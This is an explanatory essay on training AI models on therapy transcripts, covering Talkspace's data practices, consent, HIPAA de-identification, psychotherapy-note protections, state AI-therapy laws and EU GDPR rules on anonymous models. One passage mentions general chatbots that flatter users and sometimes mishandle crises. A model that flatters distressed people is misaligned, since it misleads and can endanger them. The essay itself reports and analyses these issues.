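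Nobody outside Talkspace can tell how much of Tee's training data was conversation and how much was therapists' paperwork. Fierce Healthcare's *Talkspace boosts AI investments, plans to build out behavioral health LLMs* reports that the company was building its models on de-identified clinical data consisting of millions of therapeutic interactions. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce profile puts the total at about 450 million pieces of data, including diagnoses, treatment goals and appointment notes. If each message counts as one piece, even all 140 million messages would make up less than a third of the total.

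The same profile states that Talkspace used anonymised data "that users had consented to share". Talkspace's own documents describe a weaker kind of consent. Its *Notice of Privacy Practices for Members* (2025) allows the company to de-identify health information and then use or disclose it "for any purpose, without your further authorization or consent", and gives the development of AI tools as an example. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists chat transcripts among the data used to build new products. Clients consented if it is enough that they could have read these terms before signing up, but under the notice, Talkspace does not have to ask them about AI.

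Few clients will have read the privacy policy, and people signing up for therapy are probably in a worse state than most to study one. Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, contrasts this with ordinary therapy, where clinicians get a lot of training in informed consent. On an app, Halpern told Proof News, "They just click it." Talkspace has a separate consent form for treatment, *Informed Consent*, whose stated purpose is to explain the risks and limitations of remote therapy. Under its terms, clients agree to it by using the service.

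Earlier clients had even less reason to expect a chatbot. In 2022, after three US senators asked whether Talkspace let technology companies use patients' data, its chief legal officer replied that treatment data was "strictly used for therapeutic purposes". A client who read that letter would probably have taken it to mean her own therapy, although the senators were mainly worried about advertising and Talkspace might say that a mental health chatbot serves a therapeutic purpose. The terms she originally accepted don't settle the matter either, because the notice says that any change to it applies to all the information the company already has.

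People can refuse by not using Talkspace. The policy tells those uncomfortable with how the company uses information, "please do not use the Services". Proof News found that European users can opt out of some processing, but the policy offers Americans no similar choice. Americans can ask Talkspace to delete their data, which the company says it will do unless a law or an exception prevents it. The policy does not specify whether deletion covers de-identified copies or models already trained on them.

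New York City had more bargaining power and got better terms from Talkspace. The city pays the company to offer therapy to teenagers, and more than 45,000 have enrolled, according to Talkspace's *Q4 2025 Earnings* (2026). After parents and civil liberties lawyers complained about trackers on the website, Talkspace agreed to change its data collection policy with the city. A health department spokesperson told Proof News that the arrangement now prohibits using the data for anything other than providing the service. Talkspace can evidently run a therapy programme without reusing the data, which weakens any argument that the care depends on reuse.

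In its *Tee Privacy Policy* (2026), Talkspace promises to get users' explicit permission before sending their personal information to outside AI services, such as those of Google or OpenAI, and to let them withdraw that permission later. Tee users have a clearer choice about this one kind of processing than the therapy clients had about helping to create Tee.

The records got a new owner on 17 August 2026, when Universal Health Services, which runs hundreds of psychiatric facilities, completed its $835 million purchase of Talkspace (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *‘Ultimately it’s going to be a great financial decision’*). Talkspace's policy allows it to disclose personal data to a buyer, and nothing in the policy requires either company to ask clients again. Universal is a healthcare provider and has to follow the same federal privacy law, so the sale doesn't put the messages on the open market. But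 people who confided in a start-up in 2014 now depend on the decisions of a hospital chain. Other organisations could also get the model without the records, and in February 2026 Cohen said that several were discussing their interest in it with Talkspace.

### Crisis texts and paid recordings

Crisis Text Line shared conversations for a purpose that few of its texters can have expected. The American charity's volunteers answer texts from people in crisis, some of them suicidal. It gave anonymised conversations to Loris, a company it had spun off to sell customer-service software. The charity's position was that texters had accepted its terms of service, which it linked to at the start of a conversation, but someone in crisis is in no position to weigh those terms. After Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, the charity ended it within days and asked Loris to delete the data.

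Paying clients for recordings doesn't ensure informed consent, even though they have to choose to sell. Jackson described to WHYY an anonymous website that offered people in therapy $50 for 45 minutes of clear audio from a session. Jackson and other therapists assumed that the buyer was training a language model. These clients knew they were handing over a recording and would have lost only the money by refusing, but they didn't know who was buying it or why, and they had nobody to contact if they regretted it.

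Their therapists didn't know about it. Some clients were secretly recording sessions, which is illegal in some US states. With SimplePractice's default, the client may be the one who never finds out, because the therapist controls the setting.

### Whose words are they?

Most of this debate is about clients, who have far more to lose if a transcript leaks. But developers want to copy the therapist's skill, so therapists also have reason to want a say in that.

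Some therapists also fear that they are training their replacements. Kaiser therapists went on strike in March 2026 after the company refused to rule out replacing them with AI, according to Proof News. Cohen says that Talkspace's model extends the reach of clinicians and will send more people to them. AI could replace some therapists and send more clients to others. Either way, the therapists whose replies make the model valuable get no share of that value by default. SimplePractice says it does not pay for transcripts and that therapists benefit through better notes.

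Therapists' agreement is not always free or informed. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a union steward at Kaiser, says managers often recommend Abridge to colleagues who face discipline over late notes. A Talkspace psychologist whose messages with a client later came out in court told Proof News, "When I came to understand how much information they had, I was shocked." Upheal claims most of the therapists it has spoken with assumed US privacy law prevented this kind of reuse. Upheal profits from worry about reuse, but the mistake is easy to make. A therapist who makes it can't give informed consent or properly ask a client for it.

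### Would people agree if someone asked?

The polls that reporters quote don't measure whether people would let their therapy transcripts be used to train AI. NPR cites a national YouGov survey in which about 11% of Americans were open to using AI for mental health care and 8% trusted it. It also cites a survey by the health research organisation KFF, in which about 77% worried about how AI systems would store and use their health information. People's willingness to talk to a chatbot may not predict their willingness to share a transcript with researchers. Respondents to a useful survey would need to know who wants the transcript, what for, whether anyone will profit, and whether they can withdraw. We know therapists' views mainly from those who have complained, and they are probably not typical.

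There is a serious case for sharing transcripts. I. Glenn Cohen, a bioethicist at Harvard Law School, told WHYY that waiting lists and costs keep many people from seeing a therapist, even in the United States, and that automation could help where nobody is willing or able to train enough therapists. Jon Cohen argues that millions of people already confide in general chatbots, which tend to flatter them and sometimes handle a crisis badly. If training on real sessions could make a model better at challenging people when they need it, a client who refused to share hers would be withholding help from strangers when sharing would do her little harm.

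Reusing records may already help clients directly. Talkspace runs software that alerts therapists to messages suggesting a risk of suicide. Fierce Healthcare reported that the software's accuracy rose from 83% to 92% after the company retrained it on newer data. Accuracy can mislead when few messages suggest a risk, since a system that never raised an alert would also score well. Still, this use is close to the reason clients wrote the messages, so many would probably accept it.

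The case is weaker for chatbots, because there is still little evidence that real sessions improve a strong general model. A large benefit to others is a good reason to ask people for their transcripts, but it does not show that they would agree.

Companies like opt-out systems because most people never change a default. The resulting collection is large and fairly representative, but it includes many people who didn't know they were in it. An opt-out works better when clients control it and are offered it at a sensible moment. According to Brightside's *What are session transcriptions and why are they being used?*, the online mental health provider lets clients decline transcription when they book their first session. However, that choice only covers whether a transcript is made, and a client might want accurate notes without wanting the transcript reused.

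Asking clients to opt in gives better evidence that they agree, but it produces a smaller, less representative collection. Clients who say yes probably trust their therapists, so the collection would have too few sessions that went wrong, which a model may also need to learn from. Clients are also still asked during treatment, when they have the most reason to please their therapists.

Donation could avoid some of this pressure. After therapy had ended, someone other than the therapist would ask the client to donate her transcript to a named project. She could read it first and strike out passages, including the ones about her sister. The therapist would also have to agree. The project would give a start date for training, and either of them could withdraw before then. An independent body could hold the key that links donors to transcripts, so that later versions of the model could be trained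 without the transcripts of anyone who had changed their mind. The key would need protecting, because anyone who had it could identify the donors.

Collecting donated transcripts would be slow and would never produce 140 million messages. But ChatCounselor and MentalChat16K each used only a few hundred sessions, so a few hundred willing pairs of clients and therapists would be enough to repeat either experiment.

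## What does United States law allow?

Federal law lets a company train AI on therapy transcripts without asking the clients if someone has de-identified the transcripts first. The main law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), particularly its Privacy Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes and enforces. Companies probably cannot use de-identified psychotherapy notes in the same way, because these notes are a specially protected category, but HHS does not appear to have said whether transcripts can count as psychotherapy notes. Other federal and state laws mostly deal with making recordings or selling AI therapy, and few mention training.

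### One transcript under HIPAA

Suppose the woman who sat in her car outside her sister's party sees a therapist who bills her insurer. The therapist uses AI note-taking software, which produces a word-for-word transcript of the session.

HIPAA covers health insurers, the clearinghouses that process claims, and providers who send certain information electronically, such as insurance claims. It therefore covers her therapist. It may not cover a therapist who takes only private payment and never files an electronic claim, although state confidentiality law and professional ethics still apply. HIPAA doesn't bind clients. When people in therapy sold recordings of their own sessions for $50, HIPAA did not restrict what the buyer did with them.

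The transcript is protected health information as soon as it exists, because it concerns the woman's mental health and could identify her. Her therapist may use it without her permission for treatment, payment and "health care operations". *§ 164.501 Definitions*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), lists checking the quality of care, reviewing practitioners' performance and teaching students among these operations.

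The software company is a business associate. Abridge, whose tool Kaiser therapists use, describes itself this way, according to The Markup. Under the rule reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information* (2026), business associates may use the information only as the law or their contract with the provider allows, and in general they may not do anything with it that the provider couldn't. Much therefore depends on these contracts, which clients rarely see. Nicole Alvarez, a technology policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, says in The Markup's article that they vary widely on whether the company may train models, how long it keeps data and what happens when the contract ends.

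Without the woman's authorisation, the company may train on a transcript that still identifies her only if the training counts as part of her therapist's health care operations. A clinic could argue that better note-taking software improves the quality of its own care. That argument is weaker if the company trains one model for all its customers, and weaker still if it is building a chatbot to sell to the public, since that is the company's business and not the clinic's. Foley & Lardner's *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care*, a law firm's advice to the industry, warns that training and product improvement need either a strong argument that they are part of health care operations or the patient's authorisation. Morgan Lewis' *Feeding the Machine* (2026) adds that several providers can't pool their patients' information for broad secondary use just because they share a supplier.

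An authorisation is a signed document. *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization is required* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) requires it to describe the information specifically, identify who will disclose it and who will receive it, state each purpose and give an expiry date or event, all in plain language. Accepting a privacy policy by using an app meets almost none of these conditions. The provider can't normally refuse treatment to a client who won't sign. A client who has signed may revoke her authorisation in writing, but this doesn't undo what the provider has already done in reliance on it, so she probably couldn't use HIPAA to make a company retrain a finished model.

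Selling identifiable transcripts also requires the client's authorisation, and the form must disclose the payment. No authorisation is needed when one covered organisation buys another, which would have allowed Universal Health Services to take over Talkspace's records without asking clients.

### How de-identification takes a transcript outside the law

Companies can avoid all of this by de-identifying the transcript. Under the Privacy Rule, a provider doesn't need the client's permission to use protected health information to create a de-identified version, or to give it to a business associate for that purpose, even if the provider will never use the result.

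HHS's *May a HIO de-identify information*, a 2008 answer about organisations that exchange health records, explains that de-identifying information is itself a "use" of it, so a business associate may do so only if its contract with the provider allows it. Under the same answer, either of them may use properly de-identified information for any purpose, subject to other laws. HIPAA then no longer prevents the company from training a chatbot on the transcript or selling it. The woman in the car has no part in this decision, which her therapist makes by accepting the software company's terms, perhaps without noticing the clause.

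eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* sets out two methods. The first, Safe Harbor, is a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier. The provider must remove them for the client and also for her relatives, employers and household members:

- names
- places smaller than a state, though the first three digits of a zip code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover
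- dates more precise than a year, and ages over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- web addresses and internet protocol addresses
- fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric identifiers
- full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

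The provider must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could identify the client from what remains.

For the woman in the car, this means deleting her name and her sister's, the town, the date of the party and the name of her last employer. The transcript could still say that she is out of work, drove to her sister's birthday party, sat outside and went home. A stranger could do little with those details, but her sister, who knows she missed the party, might recognise her at once.

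The last item on the list could cover an unusual story. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2021) gives the example of a patient whose record lists her occupation as president of a particular university. But software that searches for names and numbers may miss an unusual story. The "actual knowledge" condition adds little protection, because HHS says that a provider doesn't have such knowledge merely because it has read studies of how people re-identify records. A company that processes a million transcripts without anyone reading them will seldom actually know that one of them could identify someone.

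Under the second method, Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical knowledge must find that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone, even with other information they could reasonably get, is "very small", and must document the analysis. The expert can leave in dates or places that Safe Harbor would remove, but can't ignore a revealing story just because it contains no names. The rule gives no figure for "very small". The Network for Public Health Law (2020) says that the expert sets the level and that the finding has no legal expiry date, though some experts add one because risks change over time.

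Expert Determination suits conversation better, because the combination of things a client talks about is often what identifies her. But it depends heavily on an expert whom the company usually pays, and the client has no right to see the analysis. Foley & Lardner say that suppliers often fail to follow either method strictly. A transcript that meets neither method's requirements is still protected health information, even if the company calls it de-identified.

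HIPAA does little to control what happens after de-identification. If a company not covered by HIPAA works out who a patient is, it doesn't violate the Privacy Rule, though it may break a contract or a state law. California, for example, forbids re-identifying de-identified patient data. HIPAA is stricter about "limited data sets", which leave out names but may keep dates and towns. A provider may share these only for research, public health or health care operations, and the recipient must agree not to identify or contact the patients.

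The rule does allow arrangements that let clients withdraw. SimplePractice cuts the link between a transcript and its client, but HIPAA doesn't require this. A provider may give each de-identified record a code, as long as the code isn't derived from information about the client and the provider doesn't disclose how to trace it back. The woman's therapist could hold the key and tell the company which transcript to delete.

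### Is a transcript a psychotherapy note?

HIPAA gives psychotherapy notes more protection than any other mental health record. These are notes that a mental health professional records "in any medium" about a counselling conversation and keeps separate from the rest of the client's record. The definition excludes session times, medication, test results, and summaries of matters such as diagnosis, symptoms and progress. With few exceptions, a provider needs the client's authorisation to disclose these notes for any reason. According to HHS, this applies even when another clinician wants the notes for the client's treatment.

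There is a good argument that a transcript qualifies, because it documents the conversation more completely than any therapist's notes could and the definition accepts any medium. According to the explanations HHS published with the rule, reprinted in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, the department had in mind what therapists call process notes, which can include details of the conversation too sensitive for the medical record. A transcript contains many such details. It would be odd for the law to protect a therapist's three-line account of what the woman said about her sister more strictly than her exact words.

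A transcript may not count as psychotherapy notes, however, because the definition requires notes by a professional, and here software produced the text. HHS protected these notes partly because they are a therapist's personal reminders and of little use to anyone who wasn't in the room, whereas developers want transcripts because they are useful to others. HHS also said that notes a therapist routinely shares don't qualify, and a transcript is usually stored on a company's servers while software turns it into a progress note. HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, says that psychotherapy notes must not contain anything that belongs in the medical record, and most sessions include some talk of symptoms or treatment.

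Some of these objections can be answered. A therapist who dictates notes to a typist has presumably still recorded them, and a company that only stores and processes a transcript for the therapist is much like the typist. The definition also excludes summaries of symptoms, but it does not obviously exclude a client's own description of them. The requirement that the notes exist solely for the therapist's use is a harder objection to answer, because a transcript no longer meets it once a company keeps a copy to improve its product. On this reading, the transcript loses its protection because of the same reuse that a client might want protection from.

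There is therefore a fair case that a transcript counts as a psychotherapy note if a therapist stores it apart from the medical record and uses it only to prepare for the next session. The case is weak for a copy that a software company keeps by default, and HHS says that the special protection does not extend to the same information held in another place. The case is perhaps weakest for Talkspace's messages, since they are the therapy itself and the client can read them too. HHS last reviewed its guidance on psychotherapy notes in September 2017. The guidance doesn't mention recordings or AI transcripts, and no regulator appears to have said since then whether they qualify.

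If a transcript does qualify as psychotherapy notes, a company probably can't de-identify it for product development without the client's authorisation. The rule on these notes requires authorisation for "any use or disclosure", and HHS called de-identification a use in its 2008 answer. The rule also overrides the rest of the Privacy Rule, including the permission to de-identify. Its exceptions include the therapist's own use for treatment, certain disclosures that other laws require, and a provider's defence against a client's lawsuit, but not de-identification. The exception for training covers a provider's own programmes, in which "students, trainees, or practitioners in mental health" learn under supervision, so it doesn't cover training a language model.

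A company could reply that the permission to de-identify covers all protected health information, with no exception for psychotherapy notes. It could also argue that removing names protects clients, so the law shouldn't make that harder. The second argument has some force as policy, but the wording of the rule favours the client. So if regulators classified transcripts as psychotherapy notes, each client would have to sign a form, whereas now therapists accept a contract.

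### Research use

Researchers have other ways to get transcripts under HIPAA, which defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The same rules apply whoever pays for the work, so companies can use these routes too. Researchers usually ask each client for an authorisation, but they can also ask an ethics board to waive that requirement. This is usually an institutional review board, but it can also be a "privacy board", which must include at least one person with no ties to the provider or the researchers.

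eCFR's *§ 164.512 Uses and disclosures* lists the conditions for a waiver. The project must pose no more than a minimal risk to privacy, which requires a plan to protect identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as possible, and written assurances that the researchers won't reuse or pass on the information except in limited circumstances. The board must also find that the researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver, or without the identifiable information.

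Old collections can often meet these conditions. A researcher studying sessions from the 1990s may be unable to find most of the clients, and a study that only counts therapists' questions releases nothing the clients said. Training a model for release is harder to justify. If the model can reproduce passages from its training data, releasing it may break the promise not to pass the information on. It is also hard to claim that asking current clients for permission is impracticable, because their therapists see them every week.

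Boards cannot waive the requirement for a client's signed permission to use psychotherapy notes, since the exceptions for those notes don't include research waivers. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Organization Policy on the Use or Disclosure of Psychotherapy Notes for Research* (2007) states this and requires a signed form separate from the study's consent form. A university that treated transcripts as psychotherapy notes would have to get each client's signature before using them.

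### Treatment for addiction

Stricter federal rules, 42 CFR Part 2, protect records of treatment for drug and alcohol problems. Congress wanted people to seek treatment without fearing that it would lead to prosecution or the loss of a job. The rules apply to federally assisted programmes that present themselves as treating addiction, so they don't cover a session in which a client tells an ordinary therapist about her drinking.

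HHS revised these rules in 2024, and programmes have had to comply since 16 February 2026. A patient can now sign one consent that covers all future use of her records for treatment, payment and health care operations. Previously, programmes often needed a new consent for each disclosure. Providers and insurers that receive records under such a consent may mostly handle them as HIPAA allows. However, nobody may use the records against the patient in legal proceedings without her specific consent or a special court order.

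The revision makes it easier for records to move between providers and to reach software companies. Consent to the use of records for health care operations would still not clearly cover training a chatbot for the public. Part 2 now uses HIPAA's standard for de-identification, and its restrictions apply to records that would identify someone as a patient, so de-identified transcripts from these programmes can probably be reused as well. The revised rules also create a category of "SUD (substance use disorder) counseling notes", which is modelled on psychotherapy notes and requires a separate consent. Because the definitions are similar, it is also unclear whether this category includes transcripts.

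### Apps and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a therapy app whether or not HIPAA covers it. It relies mainly on a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can bring a case against a company that promises privacy and doesn't provide it.

In 2023 the FTC accused BetterHelp, a large online counselling service, of sharing users' email addresses, IP addresses and information from intake questionnaires with companies including Facebook and Snapchat for advertising, after promising to keep such data private. BetterHelp had also displayed a HIPAA seal, although no government agency had reviewed its compliance. The company agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing. The order bars it from sharing health data for advertising and requires it to get people's express consent before disclosing that data for other purposes.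 In 2024 the FTC brought a similar case against Cerebral, an online mental health provider whose tracking tools had sent information about nearly 3.2 million people to LinkedIn, Snapchat, TikTok and others. Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million and to stop using health information for most advertising.

Neither case involved session transcripts or AI training, but the same reasoning would apply to a company that promised not to train on sessions and then did. FTC staff warned in 2024 that a company could be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly rewrote its terms to let it train AI on data it already had. That warning is relevant to Talkspace's notice, under which changes apply to information the company already holds, though the FTC does not appear to have acted on any such notice from a therapy provider.

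The FTC can also order a company to delete a trained model. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage app, delete facial recognition algorithms built with photos from users the company had misled. A similar order would help therapy clients far more than deleting only a stored transcript. However, only the FTC can bring such a case, and it must show that the company misled people or treated them unfairly. Deception is harder to show when a company has disclosed its plans, even in a long privacy policy.

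### State laws on recording and AI

HIPAA sets a minimum, and states may protect clients more strictly. The oldest relevant state laws deal with recording. Most states, like federal law, allow someone to record a conversation if one participant, such as the therapist, agrees. About a dozen states, including California and Pennsylvania, generally require every participant to agree.

These laws can also apply to the company behind the software. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who called several companies' customer-service lines sued Google because its software monitored their calls. A federal judge in California let the case continue partly because Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own AI. A note-taking company that reserves the right to reuse transcripts could face a similar claim if clients haven't agreed to let it listen, though judges in California disagree about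 whether being capable of using the calls is enough.

In August 2025, Illinois enacted one of the first laws on AI in therapy, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. Under the act, before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session, a therapist must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose, and the client must agree in writing. Accepting "a general or broad terms of use agreement" doesn't count as consent, and the client can revoke consent. Fines run up to $10,000 per violation.

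The act's consent rule is much closer to informed consent than anything in HIPAA, but it covers the therapist's use of an AI tool, and the act doesn't mention training. A therapist could truthfully tell the woman in the car that the software's purpose is to draft notes, while the company keeps a de-identified transcript for development. She could object that the act makes her therapist responsible for all "data use associated with the system" and keeps what she says in therapy confidential. The company would answer that a de-identified transcript no longer discloses anything about her, and the act doesn't settle who is right. The act also exempts physicians, including psychiatrists, and its consent rule may not apply to a company that trains on old messages between clients and therapists who never used an AI tool.

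Nevada also passed a law in 2025, and five more states followed in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). The laws of Maine, Colorado and Vermont are in force, and Rhode Island's takes effect in January 2027. These laws mainly stop AI from providing therapy without a licensed professional. Tennessee's law, in force since July, instead prohibits developing or deploying AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional. Only Maine's law is known to add a rule about recording. Providers there must get the patient's consent before using AI recording tools, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026).

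Most of these states therefore regulate what a company sells more closely than what it trains on. A company may be able to train a chatbot on de-identified Illinois sessions but not to offer it as therapy there. Talkspace describes its chatbot, Tee, as a guide and not a therapist. That description could matter under such laws, but a court would also look at what the chatbot does.

Utah allows mental health chatbots but forbids the companies behind them to sell or share users' health details or messages, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation, according to Quartz (2026). The rule doesn't protect people whose sessions with human therapists were used to train a chatbot.

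California nearly adopted a broader rule. In May 2026 the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses many of the state's therapists, analysed a bill that would have banned recording or transcribing any psychotherapy session without specific consent. Governor Gavin Newsom has since vetoed what appears to be the same bill, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026). The state's older law on recording confidential conversations still applies.

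### When a transcript becomes evidence

Clients also have a privilege, which is a right to keep what they told a therapist out of court. The US Supreme Court recognised it for federal courts in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, shot and killed a man while on duty and then had about 50 counselling sessions with a clinical social worker. The man's family sued and demanded the notes from those sessions. Redmond and the social worker refused, and the trial judge told the jury it could assume the notes would have hurt her case.

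The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Redmond. It reasoned that therapy depends on trust, and that even the possibility of disclosure could stop people from speaking openly. It also refused to let judges weigh the need for evidence against privacy in each case, because a client who can't predict the result can't rely on the protection. The states have their own versions of the privilege, with different exceptions.

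The psychotherapist-patient privilege applies in legal proceedings and does not stop a company from training on a transcript. It belongs to the client, who can give it up, sometimes without meaning to. If she sues over emotional distress or calls her therapist as a witness, the other side can argue that it is entitled to see what was said in therapy. Federal courts disagree about how much a client must put her mental state at issue before she loses the protection.

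Jennifer Kamrass's case shows how much more the other side in a lawsuit can see when therapy leaves a transcript. AdventHealth, a hospital company, ended her job as a nurse practitioner in 2021, when she was nearly nine months pregnant. She began using Talkspace, a therapy service that AdventHealth provided as a benefit, to talk about supporting her family and finding work. She later sued for pregnancy discrimination, and her Talkspace therapist agreed to testify for her. Proof News reports that AdventHealth's lawyers then obtained a court order for her Talkspace records, including her messages about her marriage, finances and self-esteem. The judge eventually ruled for AdventHealth, finding that she had not supported her claim well enough.

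HIPAA permits this kind of disclosure. A provider may hand over what a court order expressly covers. If a lawyer sends a subpoena without a court order, the provider should first have evidence of reasonable efforts to notify the client, so that she can object, or to get a protective order. A protective order limits the use of the records to the case and requires the other side to return or destroy them afterwards. Treating the messages as psychotherapy notes would have helped Kamrass resist a lawyer's subpoena, but probably not a judge's order.

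Kamrass's employer, AdventHealth, could also have sought her records from a traditional therapist, and a court might have agreed. Those records would usually have been short notes, perhaps a few sentences per session. Peter Andreone, one of Kamrass's lawyers, told Proof News that AdventHealth instead had "written evidence of everything discussed".

If a company keeps identifiable transcripts for later development, they remain available to the client's opponents in court. De-identified copies are a smaller risk because it is hard to find one client's sessions among them, but de-identification doesn't help while the company still has the originals. Prompt deletion helps more. According to The Markup's article, Kaiser says it stores recordings of visits for no more than 14 days, so an employer that sought them in court two years later would find only what the therapist had written in the record.

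## What does the law in the European Union and the United Kingdom require?

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a company that wants to train a model on therapy transcripts usually needs the clients' explicit consent, a research exemption with safeguards, or anonymous transcripts. Deleting a fixed list of identifiers is not enough to make a transcript anonymous. The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. The UK kept its own version after Brexit and also has an older duty of confidentiality.

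### A transcript under the GDPR

The GDPR protects personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. HIPAA covers only certain organisations, but the GDPR applies to almost everyone who handles such data. For example, a buyer in Europe who paid clients for recordings of their sessions would have to comply with it.

Suppose the woman who sat outside her sister's party had seen a therapist in Dublin. Her transcript concerns her mental health, so it belongs to the "special categories" of data, which also include information about religion and sexuality. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using such data unless an exception applies. The ban can also cover the harmless parts of the transcript. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, cites a court ruling on this in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).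 If an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive.

The company therefore needs both a lawful basis, as it would for any personal data, and an Article 9 exception. Many AI developers choose "legitimate interest" as their lawful basis because it doesn't require consent, and the EDPB accepts that developing a conversational agent can be such an interest. But Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests, so a company that could rely on legitimate interest alone to train on ordinary customer-service chats could not do so for therapy transcripts.

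Explicit consent is the simplest exception. The woman would have to clearly state her agreement to a purpose the company had described, and she could withdraw her consent later. Talkspace's American privacy notice would not meet this standard. A second exception lets EU or national law permit scientific research on health data without consent, provided there are safeguards. Companies can do scientific research too, but routine product development probably doesn't qualify, and the rules differ between countries. The exception for providing health care covers the clinic's own work much better than a chatbot built by someone else.

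Training is also a new purpose, because the therapist made the record to treat the client. Without fresh consent, the clinic would normally have to show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. That depends on how closely the two are related, how sensitive the data are and how the new use might affect the client. The GDPR presumes that research with proper safeguards is compatible, but it doesn't presume this for a commercial chatbot.

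The principle of data minimisation also limits a company to the personal data it needs. In the MentalChat16K experiment, human raters mostly preferred models trained on machine-written sessions to models trained on real ones. A regulator could reasonably ask a company with similar results why it needs data from real clients.

### When is a transcript anonymous?

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a company can avoid all these requirements by making the transcripts anonymous. Transcripts count as anonymous if no one could identify the client by any of "the means reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology. The GDPR has no equivalent of Safe Harbor, the American checklist of 18 identifiers.

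The two systems can treat the same transcript differently. An American company can usually treat the woman's transcript as de-identified once someone has removed the identifiers on the American list. A European company also has to consider who might see it and what they already know. If the transcript stays on a university's locked server, the sister who could recognise the story is unlikely to see it, and it may count as anonymous. If the university publishes it for anyone to download, it may well be personal data.

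Whether a transcript counts as anonymous under the European test can also change over time. Matching an unusual life story to someone's social media posts once took hours of work, but a language model with web access can now do much of it cheaply. Safe Harbor's list doesn't change as technology improves, though Expert Determination, the other American method, is closer to the European test. The European approach also gives companies less certainty, and even a careful company could wrongly conclude that a transcript is anonymous.

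Under older guidance that the EDPB still uses, data may count as anonymous if no one could use it to single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer something new about them. Singling out is easy with a full transcript because all of it concerns one client, so a company would need to thoroughly assess the risk that someone could identify her.

### Coded transcripts and EDPS v SRB

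Researchers often replace names with codes and keep a key, so that they can match sessions to questionnaire scores or delete the records of a client who withdraws. European law calls such data pseudonymised. In September 2025 the EU's highest court decided an important case about pseudonymised data, *EDPS v SRB*, though the case did not involve therapy.

After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the pseudonymised comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them about this.

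The Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), summarises the ruling. Pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the people, though they remain personal for whoever holds the key. The Board still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty depends on whether the Board could identify them when it collected the comments. The court did not settle the whole dispute and sent the case back to a lower court. It applied the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

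A clinic could therefore send coded transcripts to a developer who can't tell whose they are, and the developer might be free to train on them. The clinic would still need a justification for sending them and would have to tell its clients who receives them. American clients have no such right under HIPAA once a transcript is de-identified. The ruling may be of limited help to developers, because an hour of therapy usually contains far more clues to someone's identity than a comment about bank shares.

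The court also held that a person's opinions are necessarily closely linked to that person. A therapist's interpretations of a client are opinions too, so the GDPR gives the therapist, as well as the client, rights over the transcript as long as someone can identify the therapist.

### When is a trained model anonymous?

Deleting the transcripts after training may not end a company's obligations. The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board whether a finished model ever counts as personal data. In an opinion adopted in December 2024, the Board concluded that some models do, because training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's numerical settings and people have managed to extract such data.

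Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone extracts their personal data directly from the model, and that the model reveals it in answer to a question, even by accident. A therapy chatbot could fail this test if it retold a single client's story in a recognisable form.

The company has to support its claim with documents. Regulators should look at how it chose and cleaned the data, whether it used training methods that limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted attempts to extract data. A model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to others. Regulators may also expect more testing of a model that anyone can use than of one available only to a company's staff. These requirements are sensible, but "insignificant" has no numerical threshold, so regulators in two countries could disagree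 about the same model.

If a model is not anonymous, a company that runs it is still processing clients' data and needs a justification. Another company that wants to use it should check whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the EDPB considers that unlawful training should not affect the model's later use. A company could therefore train on sessions illegally and keep using the model, although regulators can still fine it for the training and order data erased.

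The opinion helps national regulators apply the law consistently. In it, the Board restates the ban in Article 9 but does not analyse when a developer may train on sensitive data, which is the hardest question for therapy transcripts.

### The European Health Data Space

A newer EU law, the European Health Data Space regulation, will allow some training without consent. Adopted in 2025, it will require many holders of electronic health data to make them available for research, policy-making and certain other purposes. *Navigating the European Health Data Space Regulation* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, includes training and testing algorithms and AI systems in medical devices among these purposes. Most of the rules on such secondary use apply from March 2029, according to *EHDS Regulation* by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

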